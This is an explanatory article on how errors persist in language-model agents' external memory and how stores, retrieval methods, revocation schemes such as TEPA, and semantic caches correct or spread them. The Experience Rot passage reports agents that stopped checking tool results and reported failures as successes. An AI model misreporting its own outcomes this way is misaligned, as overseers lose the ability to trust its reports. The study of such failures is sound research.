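# Persistent errors in the memory of language-model agents, and how they are corrected

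## How an agent stores and reuses what it learns

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools or acting in an environment, for example by searching the web, editing a file, or booking a flight. Many agents also keep a store, a memory outside the model that the agent can read and write across tasks. With a store, an agent can use in June what it found out in March, including any errors it saved.

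The store exists because the model has no good place to keep what the agent learns. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it. Its context, the text it receives when it answers or acts, has a limited size. The survey *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) names these two limits as the main reason for external memory. Jena, Padmanabhan and Arumugam (2026), in *Application-Layer Dual Memory for Conversational AI*, point out that even a model that can take in two million tokens (word fragments) starts each new conversation from nothing, and that sending a long history on every turn costs money. Their system, CALMem, selects roughly 750 tokens of relevant history per turn.

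A store is also easier to correct than weights. A person or program can read and change an entry (one item in the store). Han and colleagues describe knowledge in weights as harder to locate and to remove without side effects. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) note in *HEAMS*, a benchmark for memory systems, that consumer assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now keep memory across sessions.

### One cycle of the store

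Suppose a user writes to an assistant agent, "Send my sister flowers for her birthday." The software around the model turns the request into a query and runs it against the memory store. The search returns two entries: "The user's sister is called Mina" and "Mina lives at 14 Elm Street, Leeds." The software adds both to the context along with the request, and the model calls a florist's ordering tool with that address. Afterwards the agent adds a new entry to the store: "3 March: ordered tulips for Mina, 14 Elm Street, Leeds. Florist confirmed."

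Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put this cycle into two lines:

$$a_t = \pi(u_t, W_t, R(M_t, u_t))$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathrm{WRITE}(M_t, W_t, u_t, a_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $W_t$ is the recent turns of the conversation, $M_t$ is the store, $R$ is the lookup, $\pi$ is the model with frozen weights, and $a_t$ is the response. The two lines form a loop because $R$ can return anything WRITE stored at an earlier turn, and the resulting response can affect what WRITE stores next.

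*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), divides writing to memory into two parts. Formation extracts candidate entries from what just happened. Evolution then combines them with existing entries, merging duplicates and settling conflicts. An agent need not run every step at every turn, and some designs look up entries only once, at the start of a task.

### What the entries hold

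The flower order could leave four kinds of entry behind.

| Kind | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A statement about a person or the world | "Mina lives at 14 Elm Street, Leeds." |
| Episode | The raw record of one task | "3 March: user asked for birthday flowers for Mina. Ordered tulips to 14 Elm Street, Leeds. Florist confirmed." |
| Lesson | A rule, summary or skill that a model wrote from one or more episodes | "Order two days ahead: this florist refuses same-day orders." |
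| Cached plan or answer | A finished piece of work, kept for reuse | "send_flowers: look up address, check delivery dates, order, save confirmation number." |

Research papers often use terms from psychology for the kinds of information an agent stores: semantic memory for facts, episodic memory for past events, and procedural memory for reusable ways of acting. Real systems combine these types. CALMem, for example, keeps short facts such as "language: Rust" in one table and past conversation, in chunks of at most 1,000 characters, in another.

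The same piece of information can therefore be stored in several places. Mina's address, for example, appears in both the fact and the episode. Xie and colleagues observe that some systems keep one item as raw conversation, as an extracted fact and as a compressed note, so deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

### Looking an entry up

With exact match, the agent stores each entry under a key and retrieves it only if the query's key is identical. A query for `sister address` or `mina_address` won't retrieve an entry stored under `sister_address`. But the right key always retrieves its entry, however many others the store holds. Jena and colleagues chose a key-value table for CALMem's facts so that a fact such as a user's stated preference for a programming language could be retrieved with certainty.

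Semantic retrieval works on meaning. A second, smaller model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The store then ranks entries by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query's vector $q$ and the entry's vector $e$:

$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

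The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. In an invented example where each vector has only two numbers, the query "Where does Mina live?" is (4, 3), which has length 5.

- "Mina lives at 14 Elm Street, Leeds" is (3, 4), also of length 5. The score is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96.
- "Mina is allergic to lilies" is (0, 2), of length 2. The score is (0 + 6) / 10 = 0.6.
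- "The printer takes A4 paper" is (3, −4), of length 5. The score is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

CALMem uses vectors of 384 numbers, drops every chunk that scores below 0.4, and returns at most the five best. Under that rule, the address ranks first, the allergy ranks second, and the printer is left out. The score doesn't depend on whether an entry is true or when it was written.

Search by word overlap, usually done with BM25, lies between the two. BM25 scores an entry by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words and less to each repetition of a word, and adjusts for the entry's length. A query need not match a whole key, but it must use the same words. In *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), Mem0, a company that sells a memory layer for agents, reports that "what meetings did I attend?" failed to match entries containing "attending a meeting" until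 its engineers normalised verb forms. Word overlap does better on filenames, version numbers and error codes, where a near match is useless. Hu and colleagues call semantic retrieval the default in most agent memory frameworks, though some systems, including Mem0's, now combine it with keyword search.

### False, stale and missed entries

Mina's flowers can go to the wrong house for three quite different reasons.

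A false entry is wrong when the agent writes it, as when the user says "41 Elm Street" and the agent records 14. A stale entry was correct when written but no longer is, as when the user's sister Mina lived at number 14 in March and moved in May. In a retrieval miss, the store holds the correct address but the lookup fails to return it. The agent may have filed it under `mina_address` and searched for `sister_address`, or the address may rank sixth when the lookup returns only five entries. The model then works without the address, or with whatever the lookup returned instead.

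False entries, stale entries and misses look alike from the outside, but they need different repairs. Deleting a false entry loses nothing, because it has no value as a record of the past. A stale entry may still answer a question about where Mina used to live. A miss requires fixing the lookup or the key, and deleting entries only makes the problem worse.

These cases can also occur together. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) gives the example of a store that holds "Website Redesign | Deadline: March 15". When the deadline moves, the agent adds "Deadline UPDATED: April 20" as a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged. If someone then asks for the deadline, both entries resemble the question, and the lookup may return the outdated March 15 date.

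Much of the literature calls these errors hallucinations. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) defines memory hallucinations as errors or inconsistencies in storing, updating or retrieving information, and lists fabricated memories, outdated memories, unresolved conflicts and incorrect retrievals. In one of its examples, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has changed an earlier dislike, but the system extracts the false entry "Dislikes parrots". The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines memorization hallucinations by how the agent uses its memory. The agent "implicitly assumes its memory to be accurate and reliable" without checking the content, and so may rely on outdated, fabricated or conflated memories. Under this definition, an old address does no harm if the agent verifies it before ordering. The first definition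 suggests keeping stored memories accurate and the second suggests checking them before use, and neither remedy makes the other unnecessary.

### Why a stored error differs from a wrong answer

When a model gives a wrong answer in a conversation, the user may object, and the text leaves the context once the conversation ends. But a wrong entry in the agent's memory stays there, and each time a lookup returns it, the model receives it as background information, in the same form as every other entry.

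Before each turn, CALMem prepends a block of retrieved memory to the model's instructions, where a fact appears as a line such as "[preference] language: Rust". The underlying database table has a column for the time of writing, but the line shows neither that time nor whether the user stated the fact or the agent inferred it. The model therefore has little basis for doubting the fact. It may also be unable to check the original evidence. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current products, warns that when software summarises a long conversation to save space, a mistaken conclusion can remain after its supporting material has left the context.

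Some of these entries come from the agent's own statements. Mem0's current system stores sentences such as "I've booked your flight for March 3" with the same weight as what the user says. This fixes a gap in the older version, which often ignored the agent's statements, but if the booking failed, the store now holds a false entry that reads like a confirmation. Chen and colleagues describe a case of this sort in which an assistant recalls that a user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive, the user replies by naming Linda and Joseph, and the memory system saves Mark.

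A stored error can also spread from an entry to the agent's actions, and from those actions to new entries. This is called error propagation. If 14 Elm Street was the wrong address, the episode of 3 March now repeats it alongside the florist's confirmation, which shows only that the florist accepted the order.

### Adding, updating, invalidating and deleting

Mina moves to Bristol, and the user mentions it. A store may offer up to four operations for dealing with the news:

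- **Add** writes "Mina lives in Bristol" as a new entry and leaves the Leeds entry alone.
- **Update** changes the existing entry. In the simplest form it overwrites Leeds with Bristol, and Leeds is gone.
- **Invalidate** marks the Leeds entry as no longer current and keeps it out of ordinary retrieval, without deleting it.
- **Delete** removes the Leeds entry.

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) illustrates the last two with an earlier version of Mem0, which had a DELETE command, and with Zep, a memory system built on a graph of linked facts, which keeps an outdated link but timestamps it as invalid. To correct Leeds when the news arrives, a system must first recognise that the new sentence concerns a fact it already holds (same-fact detection). Adding the sentence takes less work because it doesn't require this judgement.

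Many memory systems only add new entries. Hu and colleagues call this the "naive strategy" and object that it ignores contradictions between entries and the period for which each one holds. Orogat writes that most current designs append new information and leave stored entries unchanged. "Most" may be too strong for research systems. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies fourteen of them by how they maintain their entries, and all fourteen do more than append: five have a language model merge or edit entries, five keep dated versions, and four evict or overwrite material to save space. Eviction doesn't reliably correct errors, though, since it can drop a true entry and keep a false one. When Zhou and colleagues tested systems on changing facts, append-only stores and popular fact-extraction tools had trouble replacing a specific old value,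 and systems without any such maintenance returned stale facts.

A memory system may also be designed only to add entries. Most papers describe Mem0 as a system that adds, updates and deletes, but in April 2026 the company announced an algorithm that only adds. It said it made the change because overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletes sometimes removed facts that mattered later. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new algorithm keeps both cities in the store, and ranking at retrieval has to put the current one first. Developers can still delete entries by hand. Tests for *StaleBench* (2026) confirmed that version 2.0.11 of the software no longer chooses between adding and updating when it writes.

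Mem0's own results are mixed. On LongMemEval, which tests memory over many conversations, its score for questions about updated knowledge rose from 79.5 to 93.6. On BEAM, which uses much longer histories, it scored 35.7 for resolving contradictions at one million tokens, its lowest score in ten categories.

A memory system can also fail to perform an operation it supports when a user requests it. Goel and colleagues had users ask agents to change 164 stored facts, and none of the five memory systems they tested carried out more than 3.66% of the edits. Out of 100 requests to forget something, the best system fulfilled 47 and three systems fulfilled none. Some of these failures come from how the researchers connected the systems. For instance, their setup did not give the agent access to Mem0's delete function.

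## Why an exact-match store keeps returning a wrong entry

A store that looks up entries by exact key can keep returning a wrong value long after someone has told the agent the right one.

### The Lagos office and the Nigeria branch

Suppose an agent schedules calls for a company with an office in Lagos. Early on it saves this entry:

`Lagos office time zone` → UTC+0

Lagos is on UTC+1 all year, so the entry is wrong from the start. A week later a user asks for a call at 10:00 Lagos time. The agent looks up `Lagos office time zone`, receives UTC+0, and sends an invitation for 10:00 UTC, which is 11:00 in Lagos.

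The lookup worked as designed because the query matched the key. The match doesn't depend on the value or on the missed call, so the store returns UTC+0 on the hundredth query just as it did on the first.

Then someone in Lagos complains that the branch's clock runs an hour ahead of UTC. The agent saves the correction, but the model makes up a key from the words of the complaint:

`Nigeria branch clock` → UTC+1

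From now on the store behaves like this:

| Query | Value returned |
|---|---|
| `Lagos office time zone` | UTC+0 |
| `Nigeria branch clock` | UTC+1 |
| `Lagos timezone` | nothing |

The system can detect the contradiction only if some part of it reads both entries together. Saving `Nigeria branch clock` only checks whether that exact key already exists, which it doesn't, and each read returns at most one entry. The agent will probably phrase its next query much as it phrased the original key, so it will keep retrieving the wrong entry.

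If the agent had reused the old key, the result would have depended on the store's write rule. Under last-write-wins, the store keeps only the newest value for each key, so UTC+1 would have replaced UTC+0 and fixed the error. An append-only store would have kept both values under that key and passed both to the model.

In CALMem, the assistant memory described earlier, writing a correction under the right key doesn't always replace the old value. Jena and colleagues make each combination of session and key unique, so a new value overwrites an old one only if the agent writes both in the same session. If the agent stores a fact on Monday and corrects it in a new session on Thursday, the correction creates a new row and leaves Monday's row in place. The agent's delete tool also works only on the current session, and facts never expire. Searching the facts of all sessions by key pattern could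 bring up both rows, but the agent has to choose to do it.

### How often the keys fail to match

An agent would rarely have this problem if it always used the same key for the same thing. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, measured how consistently a language model does this. They had a 7-billion-parameter model assign keys to conversation turns from LongMemEval, and it used 1,025 different keys for the 1,198 turns it gave keys to. The sample included 32 questions about a fact that a user had stated and later revised. The model gave keys to both statements for 14 of these questions, and the two keys differed in all 14 cases.

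Showing the model the keys already in the store produced two matching pairs out of 32. It also led the model to reuse keys where it shouldn't, and the share of keys that appeared under more than one question rose from 4.2% to 29.4%. A larger model may well do better, and Deng and Sinchaisri don't rule out that a system trained for the task would.

Simpler text reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), a model filed a stream of about 6,000 tokens of short, formulaic facts under 346 keys when 239 would have been enough. A correction filed under one of the extra keys may never reach the entry it was meant to correct.

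Deng and Sinchaisri also measured how much correct keys help, using 1,200 queries about artificial facts that changed up to four times. When every revision carried the right key and the store retired the old value, no query brought back an outdated value. When the store held the same facts but ignored the keys, 70.3% of queries did. When the researchers deliberately damaged the keys so that the store missed 5% of matches, 10.0% of queries brought back an outdated value. The figure rose to 37.0% with 20% of matches missed and 59.2% with 40% missed.

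Their store uses keys for writing but ranks entries by shared words when reading, so after a missed match the model usually sees both the old and new values. In the Lagos store, the model would receive only one of them, with no sign that the other exists.

The opposite failure can also occur, when two different facts are stored under one key and the newer replaces the older. At a false-match rate of 5%, 6.1% of queries had lost their current value, and at 20%, 22.5% had. Matching keys more loosely to catch `Nigeria branch clock` increases this risk.

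### A store that saves only what worked

An agent receives a corrected fact as a statement, but when a stored action goes out of date, often the only sign is a failure, and many memory designs discard failures. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes two earlier agent memories, Synapse and AWM, as built solely from successful runs. *Flash-Fusion* (Patherya, Dhekne and Romero, 2025) also keeps only the plans of queries that ran successfully. The plan cache in *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) looks up plans by exact keyword to avoid false matches.

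Keeping only successes sounds sensible, since a failed run makes a poor recipe. But suppose the store holds

`book Lagos meeting room` → "use the RoomDesk form"

and the office moves to a different booking system. The agent gets a booking task and the store returns the RoomDesk entry. The agent fills in the form and the booking fails. Because the store accepts only successes, the agent writes nothing. The store is now in exactly the state it was in before the task, so the next booking goes the same way.

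The loop ends only when the agent departs from the entry and its alternative happens to work. Say the agent follows the entry with probability $\eta$, and otherwise tries something that succeeds with probability $p$. Each task then ends the loop with probability $(1-\eta)p$, so the expected number of tasks until it ends is

$$\frac{1}{(1-\eta)\,p}$$

An agent that follows the wrong entry 95% of the time and succeeds in 30% of its improvised attempts needs about 67 tasks, on average, to book the room for the first time. Without a store, it would have booked the room 30% of the time from the first day. An agent that always follows the entry never corrects it, and last-write-wins doesn't help because there is no new write.

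The agent may also misjudge whether its action succeeded. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on small synthetic services whose interfaces changed without notice. Agents that had succeeded with a tool stopped checking its results, and after the change they reported failures as successes. A store that relied on those reports would save the broken action again as a new success.

Saving failed runs along with successful ones doesn't help much by itself. On shopping tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, adding failed runs raised Synapse's score from 40.6 to 41.7 and lowered AWM's from 44.4 to 42.2. *ReasoningBank*'s method, in which a model draws lessons from both successes and failures, improved from 46.5 to 49.7 when failures were added. These figures don't isolate the effect of stale entries, but they suggest that a failure needs to change either the store or what the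 agent does next.

Patherya and colleagues' system answers questions about sensor data by having a small model fit a cached plan to the new question. If the fitting produces an error, a full planner builds a plan from scratch, so a bad cached plan doesn't block the task. The system would still use a plan that passes the checks but computes the wrong quantity.

### TEPA: letting contradiction retire an entry

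In August 2026 Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, described a store that keeps exact keys and adds a way for later evidence to take an entry out of use. A function $\kappa$ turns each observation $x$ into a key, and a function $\nu$ turns it into a value. Two observations conflict when the keys agree and the values don't:

$$\mathrm{conflict}(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{1}[\kappa(x_i) = \kappa(x_j) \land \nu(x_i) \neq \nu(x_j)]$$

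The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Two observations filed under `Lagos office time zone`, one with UTC+0 and one with UTC+1, give 1. If the agent files the UTC+1 observation under `Nigeria branch clock` instead, the keys differ, so the result is 0 and TEPA leaves both entries in use.

Each entry stores its key, value, creation time, state, and separate counts of the observations that supported and contradicted it. An entry in the *hypothesis* state is a candidate that retrieval ignores, while an *active* entry can be retrieved. A *revoked* entry has been invalidated and is kept in an archive, where people can inspect it and later evidence can restore it.

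### The drift experiment

To test this, Zhou and colleagues built a stream of tasks in which a hidden setting decides which tool works. The task descriptions look alike whatever the setting. Each run has 160 tasks in four phases of 40: stable conditions, light change, full reversal, and a return phase. The researchers ran it with 50 random seeds, then repeated the experiment with real CSV and JSON files and real tool libraries. In that version, the reversal changed the accepted tool for CSV tasks but not for JSON tasks.

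The scores below are success rates during full reversal.

| Method | Controlled test | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Last-write-wins | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Reactive forgetting: clear the memory after a detected failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The append-only store did well in the stable and light-change phases because its entries were still correct. After the reversal, it did worse than an agent with no memory. TEPA's score in the controlled test fell to 0.211 when revocation was switched off.

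Last-write-wins scored exactly the same as append-only, even though it is designed to replace old values. The cause is the success-only trap. In this experiment, the last-write-wins store saves only successful experiences, so the outdated tool stays in place until another tool succeeds. Zhou and colleagues attribute the matching scores to the design of the benchmark. A last-write-wins store that also recorded failures might have done much better, but the experiment doesn't include one.

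Reactive forgetting is crude, but it closes about four-fifths of the gap between append-only and TEPA in the controlled test, so most of the gain comes from responding to failure at all. Another baseline, oracle reset, clears the memory at the true moment of each change but scored only 0.812. According to the paper, this is because it falls back on the same weak program for choosing actions. TEPA's lead over oracle reset can't come from noticing the change sooner, so it must depend on how quickly the agent picks up a working replacement. That speed could be quite different outside the simulation.

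### When a store is worse than nothing

Zhou and colleagues measure the damage with a pollution index, where $S$ is the success rate in a given phase:

$$\mathrm{MPI} = \frac{S_{\text{no memory}} - S_{\text{method}}}{S_{\text{no memory}}}$$

For the append-only store during reversal, the index is (0.309 − 0.210) / 0.309, or about 0.32. With the store, the agent succeeded about a third less often than it would have with no memory. A negative index means the memory helped, and TEPA's is about −2.1.

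They also give a condition under which an append-only store must do worse than none. Let $\xi$ be the chance that retrieval exposes the agent to a stale entry, and $\eta$ the chance that the agent follows the entry once exposed. Let $b$ be the gain in success that the still-valid entries bring, compared with having no memory. The store does harm overall when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

An agent might succeed on 50% of tasks alone and 80% with a store of valid entries, so that $b$ = 0.30. If stale entries turn up in 40% of its tasks and it follows them 90% of the time, its success rate falls by 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, from 80% to 44%.

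The argument assumes that the current value is also available under the same key, so that following the stale value always turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the Lagos store, the right value is under a different key, and the agent might have got the time zone wrong even without memory, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly. But exact lookup still pushes $\xi$ close to 1 for any task that uses the bad key.

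### Forty-nine failures

TEPA decides when to revoke an entry partly from its whole record. With $s$ supporting observations and $f$ conflicting ones, it estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

This is the mean of the posterior distribution (the updated estimate after the evidence), given a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. That prior adds the 1 and 2. TEPA revokes an entry if it has at least five observations and $q$ is below 0.3.

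An entry with 20 successes and no failures has $q$ = 21/22, or about 0.95. After 48 failures, $q$ = 21/70, which is exactly 0.3 and not yet below the threshold. The 49th failure lowers it to 21/71, about 0.296, and the store removes the entry. Each earlier success delays removal by a little over two failures. The reversal phase lasts only 40 tasks, so an entry with this record would stay in the store throughout.

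TEPA therefore also runs a test that ignores old successes and considers only recent outcomes. Once at least three outcomes for the key are available, it revokes the entry if its recent success rate is below 0.34. With a window of exactly three outcomes, one success and two failures give a rate of 0.333, so TEPA revokes the entry after its second failure in a row, even after 20 earlier successes. TEPA's score of 0.950 corresponds to two failures in 40 tasks, and the errors cluster in the first few tasks after the reversal. When Zhou and colleagues tried a longer window, the store adapted more slowly.

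A short window can also lead TEPA to revoke a good entry by chance. An action that works four times in five will fail at least twice in a given set of three attempts about 10% of the time, and TEPA would then revoke its entry. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because they use deterministic programs in which a tool that suits the current setting keeps working. Any store that retires entries by counting outcomes risks removing good entries by mistake if it reacts quickly and keeping wrong ones too long if it reacts slowly.

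A new value also needs evidence to enter the active set. It becomes a candidate after three supporting observations, and then needs $q$ of at least 0.6 or a successful trial to become active. A variant, TEPA-Full, tries each candidate on three tasks before activating it: one where it should help, one where it might do harm, and one from an unrelated area. The candidate passes if at least 60% of the trials go well and it succeeds on the task it should help with.

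Zhou and colleagues tested this variant on a stream of changing user preferences. During reversal, the append-only store scored 0.138, no memory 0.837 and TEPA-Full 0.872. TEPA-Full avoided the harm of outdated preferences, but its score over the whole stream, 0.910, was statistically the same as that of no memory. Adding the same trial step to last-write-wins raised its overall score from 0.686 to 0.863, so checking candidates before storing them accounts for much of the improvement.

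### When last-write-wins is enough

TEPA and the Lagos store both look entries up by exact key, and the drift results would make no sense if exact matching were at fault. The Lagos store lacks a stable key and an event that removes the old value.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which includes the FactConsolidation question set. The agent reads a stream of facts, 6,000 to 262,000 tokens long, containing pairs of statements in which the first is true and the later one has been rewritten to contradict it. The agent is told to trust the later statement. Single-hop questions need one fact, such as the country where a tool was created, while multi-hop questions require combining several, for example to find where a person's spouse died.

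Zhou and colleagues found that TEPA and last-write-wins both answered 89.0% of the single-hop questions correctly with the shortest stream, compared with 63.0% for TEPA without revocation and 58.3% for append-only. In this test, every correction is stated outright, and a parser files it under the same subject and relation as the original. Overwriting the old value is therefore enough, and TEPA's counters, archive and trials don't improve the score.

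*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) reports something similar for MemStrata, a product that Yadav develops. MemStrata files facts by subject and relation, and retires the old value when a new one arrives under the same pair. On four tests of changing facts about software, it answered 95% to 100% correctly, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary semantic retrieval. Each test has only 20 to 30 scenarios. These were written from templates that state one changeable value, so the subject-relation keys were about as easy to extract as possible.

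Zhou and colleagues also supplied their keys from a fixed schema. In the drift tests, the key combines task type, domain and input type, so no model has to make up a name. When they corrupted keys at random, TEPA's success during reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.908 with 5% of keys corrupted, 0.886 with 10%, and 0.777 with 20%. Even the lowest result is far above the result with no memory, but 20% is far less corruption than Deng and Sinchaisri found when a model invented keys for open conversation. Zhou and colleagues leave keys written by language models to future work.

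### Linked facts and very long streams

TEPA does badly on the harder parts of MemoryAgentBench. With the shortest stream, it answered 4% of multi-hop questions correctly, while the append-only store answered 8%. With the 262,000-token stream, it answered no single-hop questions correctly, while the append-only store answered 35%. Each run used only 20 to 100 questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to the selection of entries for the context, which TEPA doesn't handle. But every store in the test selected entries in the same way, by shared words, so selection alone doesn't explain why keeping every entry worked better than revoking some on the long stream. False matches between keys could have produced this result by causing TEPA to revoke valid entries.

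Multi-hop questions are hard even when the stored values are current. Suppose a store correctly records that Amara has moved from the Lagos office to the Nairobi office, and that the Nairobi office is on UTC+3. A user asks which time zone Amara works in. A search for entries that share words with the question finds Amara's office but may well miss the time zone, because the question doesn't mention Nairobi.

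*Contract Memory Compiler* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem while keeping last-write-wins and exact keys. The system first determines the current value for each pair of subject and relation. It then starts from the names in the question and uses each value as the next subject to look up, for up to five steps. It answered 78.25% of multi-hop FactConsolidation questions correctly across all stream lengths, and 61.0% at 262,000 tokens. With a limit of one step, the overall figure was 5.5%. When the system used the old values to choose which entries to read, and updated the values only afterwards, it scored 21.5%. It had retrieved the wrong entries, much like looking up the time zone of Lagos for someone who now works in Nairobi.

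Systems can also score well on the long single-hop test. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) reports 82% with GPT-4o mini and 93% with GPT-4o at 262,000 tokens. Its method retrieves the evidence, has the model list the candidate values, and then applies the rule for choosing among them as a separate step.

### Stale memory with real language models

The drift and preference experiments used programmed executors instead of a language model. A model might be less likely to reuse an entry that had just failed, so its $\eta$ could be lower than the simulation assumes. Later tests with language agents suggest that it is often high. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on databases and interfaces that changed between tasks without notice. Across 700 tasks, the success rate of an agent with ordinary retrieval memory fell from 0.834 to 0.184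 after the changes. Every time a change had made a remembered answer wrong, the agent submitted that answer anyway. It also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, as might happen when a record has moved, while an agent without memory took one.

In *Experience Rot*, agents that had used a tool before did worse than newcomers when the tool changed without notice and its documentation was incomplete. Labels giving the tool's version and pointers to the documentation didn't reliably help. Checking the stored result did, but it required extra calls to the model.

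## What searching by meaning gains and loses

An exact key works only if the agent words its query the same way each time. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, logged the searches of three small open-source agents. On a set of open-ended research questions, 5% of the agents' queries exactly repeated an earlier query from the same session, compared with 12% for people. But when an agent wrote two queries for the same question, 35% to 83% of all the different words in them appeared in both, depending on the question set.

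Semantic retrieval can use shared words, and it can also link texts that have none in common. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) gave a lookup a question and a list of attribute names, such as `hiking_preference`, whose old values the store had replaced. The lookup had to determine from these whether the store held an outdated value on the question's subject. Mullick and Tüzün then reworded 115 questions to share no content word with any name. A lookup based on word overlap fell to 0.50, the score for guessing. A "name lookup", which compares the vectors of the question and the names, lost only 0.02. Its score fell more, from 0.92 to 0.74, when the list grew to 60 names.

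In *Entity-Collision*, Deng (2026) found a similar pattern in long conversations. On LongMemEval, a test of conversational memory, adding vector search to word search put the right conversation first 24 to 32 percentage points more often when the question and the record shared few words, but made no measurable difference when they shared many. On LoCoMo, another such test, a small embedding model lowered scores on two types of question by 7 and 9 points because near matches displaced records that contained the right words.

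### Hits, false hits and missed hits

The risk is greatest when an agent reuses a finished answer or plan. A *semantic cache* stores past requests with their answers or plans. For each new request, it finds the most similar stored request and compares the similarity score $s$ with a threshold $\tau$.

- A **hit** occurs when $s \geq \tau$, and the agent reuses the stored answer or plan.
- A **false hit** is a hit whose stored answer or plan is wrong for the new request.
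- A **missed hit** occurs when $s < \tau$ although the stored answer or plan would have been right.

In ordinary memory search, the model receives several entries and can ignore a poor match. A cache of finished answers skips the model call when it finds a match, so the model can't reject a poor one.

Two published pairs of requests show how hard it is to choose a similarity threshold. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026), "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?" ask for the same thing but score only about 0.65. In *SemanticALLI* (Chillara, Kline and colleagues, 2026), "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" score about 0.96, but their charts need different data because DDA and GA4 stand for different ways of crediting revenue to advertising.

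| Threshold | NVDA pair, 0.65 | Revenue pair, 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Correct hit | False hit |
| 0.80 | Missed hit | False hit |
| 0.97 | Missed hit | Correctly kept apart |

A low threshold produces false hits and a high one produces missed hits. A threshold in between gets both pairs wrong.

The scores come from different papers and different embedding models, so a single model might not rank the pairs this way. But Basu also reports a score of 0.91 for "check email" and "send email", which need different tools. That is well above the 0.65 for the two NVDA requests.

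### Wrong answers at a fixed threshold

Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, measured this trade-off on 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches. The cache started empty and received the requests one at a time. Both percentages in each cell below are shares of all requests.

| Threshold | Chat prompts: served / wrong | Web searches: served / wrong |
|---|---|---|
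| 0.80 | 99.7% / 11.4% | 85.6% / 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% / 5.2% | 28.1% / 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% / 2.7% | 10.9% / 1.4% |

With a similarity threshold of 0.80, about 40% of the cache's search answers were wrong. When the threshold was 0.99, the cache answered only about one search in nine, and about an eighth of those answers still counted as wrong.

The true error rates are probably lower, especially at strict thresholds. When people checked the benchmark's labels, they found that about 80% of the supposedly wrong matches scoring between 0.97 and 0.99 were reusable. Even so, a threshold that suits chat prompts can work poorly for short searches, where changing one word often changes the meaning.

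### Checking a match before serving it

Xin and Abouelseoud also tested a verifier, a second model that checks uncertain matches. The cache serves any match that scores at least 0.97 and rejects those below a lower threshold, such as 0.80. For scores in between, the verifier checks whether the stored answer fits the new request. This adds information, because the similarity score only compares the new request with the earlier one.

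With a perfect verifier, the share of requests served would have risen by up to 20.6 percentage points for chat and 27.9 for search, at the same error rate as a fixed threshold. A small off-the-shelf model gained only 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat, and on search it did worse than the fixed threshold at five of six settings and tied at the other. Larger off-the-shelf models were no better at telling right matches from wrong ones.

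Training the small model on examples from the same kind of traffic helped more. The trained verifier beat the fixed threshold at all 18 settings across three datasets, by up to 6.9 points on chat and 2.3 on search. Each check took about 33 milliseconds, but only uncertain matches need one, so the average request took 9 to 19 milliseconds longer.

The training needs reliable labels and fairly stable traffic. When the researchers flipped more than about 30% of the labels, training made the verifier worse. Even with correct labels, training on several years of customer-support messages to Comcast lowered the verifier's score from 0.86 to 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The share of uncertain matches that were reusable rose from 1.0% in the earlier messages used for training to 5.2% in the later test messages. A simple statistical test on the labels detected this change, but only partway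 through the test period.

### vCache and its error budget

*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) describes an earlier system, vCache, in which the operator sets an error budget $\delta$ instead of a similarity threshold. The error budget is the largest acceptable share of requests that receive a wrong cached answer.

For each stored entry, vCache estimates how the chance of a correct match depends on similarity:

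$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s) = \sigma(\gamma(s-\theta))$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance reaches one half at similarity $\theta$, and $\gamma$ controls how steeply it rises. vCache fits both numbers to that entry's past matches, then makes a pessimistic estimate $r$ of the chance that reusing the answer now would be wrong. It serves the answer with probability

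$$\min\left(1, \frac{\delta}{r}\right)$$

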